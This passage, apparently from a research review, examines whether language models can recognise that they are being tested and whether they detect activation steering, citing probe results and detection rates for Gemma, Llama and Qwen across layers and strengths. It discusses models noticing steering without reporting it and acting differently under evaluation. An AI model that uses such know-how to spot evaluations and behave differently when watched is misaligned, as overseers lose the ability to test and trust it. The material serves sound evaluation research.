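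Feng and colleagues also checked for unspoken recognition with a probe trained to separate activations at the answer "Testing" from those at "Deployment". On prompts the model had not yet begun to reason about, holding 30,000 neurons lowered the probe's score by 1.98, but holding random neurons lowered it by 1.07. More than half of the apparent loss of recognition could therefore come from any disturbance of that size. The probe also reads the input to the last layer, where a lower score may reflect a weaker tendency to say "testing" rather than a loss of recognition.

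A vector can apparently also change how often a model recognises a test without representing the concept of a test. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering GPT-OSS-20b with sycophancy-related features raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering with scheming-related features.

### When the model notices the steering

Steering might also reveal the test to the model. A model that notices outside interference with its activations could infer that someone is experimenting on it, which is the belief the evaluator wanted to remove. Claude and several open models sometimes report injected concepts without special training, and training can make these reports far more reliable.

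Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to detect whether a vector had been injected and identify the concept it represented. They built the vectors much as Lindsey did and tested the models on 121 concepts that had not appeared in training. After fine-tuning, Gemma 2 9B detected 90.8% of injections, up from none, with no false alarms on unsteered prompts.

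Its detection depended sharply on strength. With the injection at layer 28 of 42, Gemma detected almost nothing below α = 1 and more than 90% of injections by α = 2. Fonseca Rivera and Africa had expected a threshold of this kind from a simple model of the best possible detector, in which detectability is

α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

Σ describes how activations ordinarily vary from prompt to prompt. Along a single direction, the formula gives the size of the push divided by the usual spread of activations in that direction. Even a small push is therefore easy to notice in a direction where activations hardly vary.

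Detection also depended on injection depth. When Gemma was trained and tested with injections at 25% depth, it gave a false positive on every unsteered prompt, so its answers were useless. At 50%, 67% and 83% depth, it detected at least 95% of injections. Llama 3 8B detected only 35% at 50% depth but 88% at 67%.

The trained models did not recognise every kind of steering. Gemma detected between 64% and 96% of vectors whose cosine similarity to the training vectors was about 0.7 or more, but at most 9% of those below 0.3. An evaluation vector built from prompt pairs could fall in either group. Training also lowered Gemma's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 82.8% to 13.0%, and steering it towards wrong answers succeeded 39.6% of the time, up from 14.1%. The results show that a model's activations contain enough information to reveal steering, but not that an ordinary model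 uses that information during a safety test.

A grid search over layers and strengths can measure detection as well as the intended effect. A 2026 search did this in Gemma3-27B for the concepts garlic, silk and wrists. At each layer, it found the highest strength that left the text coherent, then tested fractions of that strength. For each combination of layer and strength, a judge scored how much the concept shaped open-ended answers such as short stories. To measure detection, the experimenter told the model that concepts might be injected and used Macar and colleagues' forced identification, which supplies the "yes" and leaves the model to name the concept.

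Results differed greatly between concepts. For garlic, almost every setting with an effect above 30% had a detection rate above 90%, so the model could usually name the concept when the effect was clear. For silk, steering at layer 29 with 85% of the maximum dose had an effect of 48.2% and a detection rate of 0%. These estimates are rough, and the silk setting was the best of many.

Qwen3-32B named the right concept in only one of 14,040 trials. But the strongest effect in any cell was only 5.6%, so the steering may have been too weak for this result to show that the model can't detect it.

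The experimenter warns that a model may detect steering without reporting it. Silk illustrates this danger, and Gemma never reported it in Macar and colleagues' trials either. Forced identification gets round the model's default "no", but it counts a detection only if the model names the right concept, so a model that noticed a disturbance and guessed "apple" would have scored zero. Noticing the disturbance may be enough to spoil an evaluation, because a model can suspect an experiment without knowing which concept was injected.

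The silk cell therefore shows that steering worked and the model did not name the concept, but not that the steering went unnoticed. The measured rates also come from prompts that told the model to expect injections, but an evaluator steering against evaluation awareness would give no such warning. Claude Opus 4.1 seldom recognised an injected concept without a warning, so open reports would probably be rarer still in a real evaluation, and their absence would be even weaker evidence that the model had noticed nothing.
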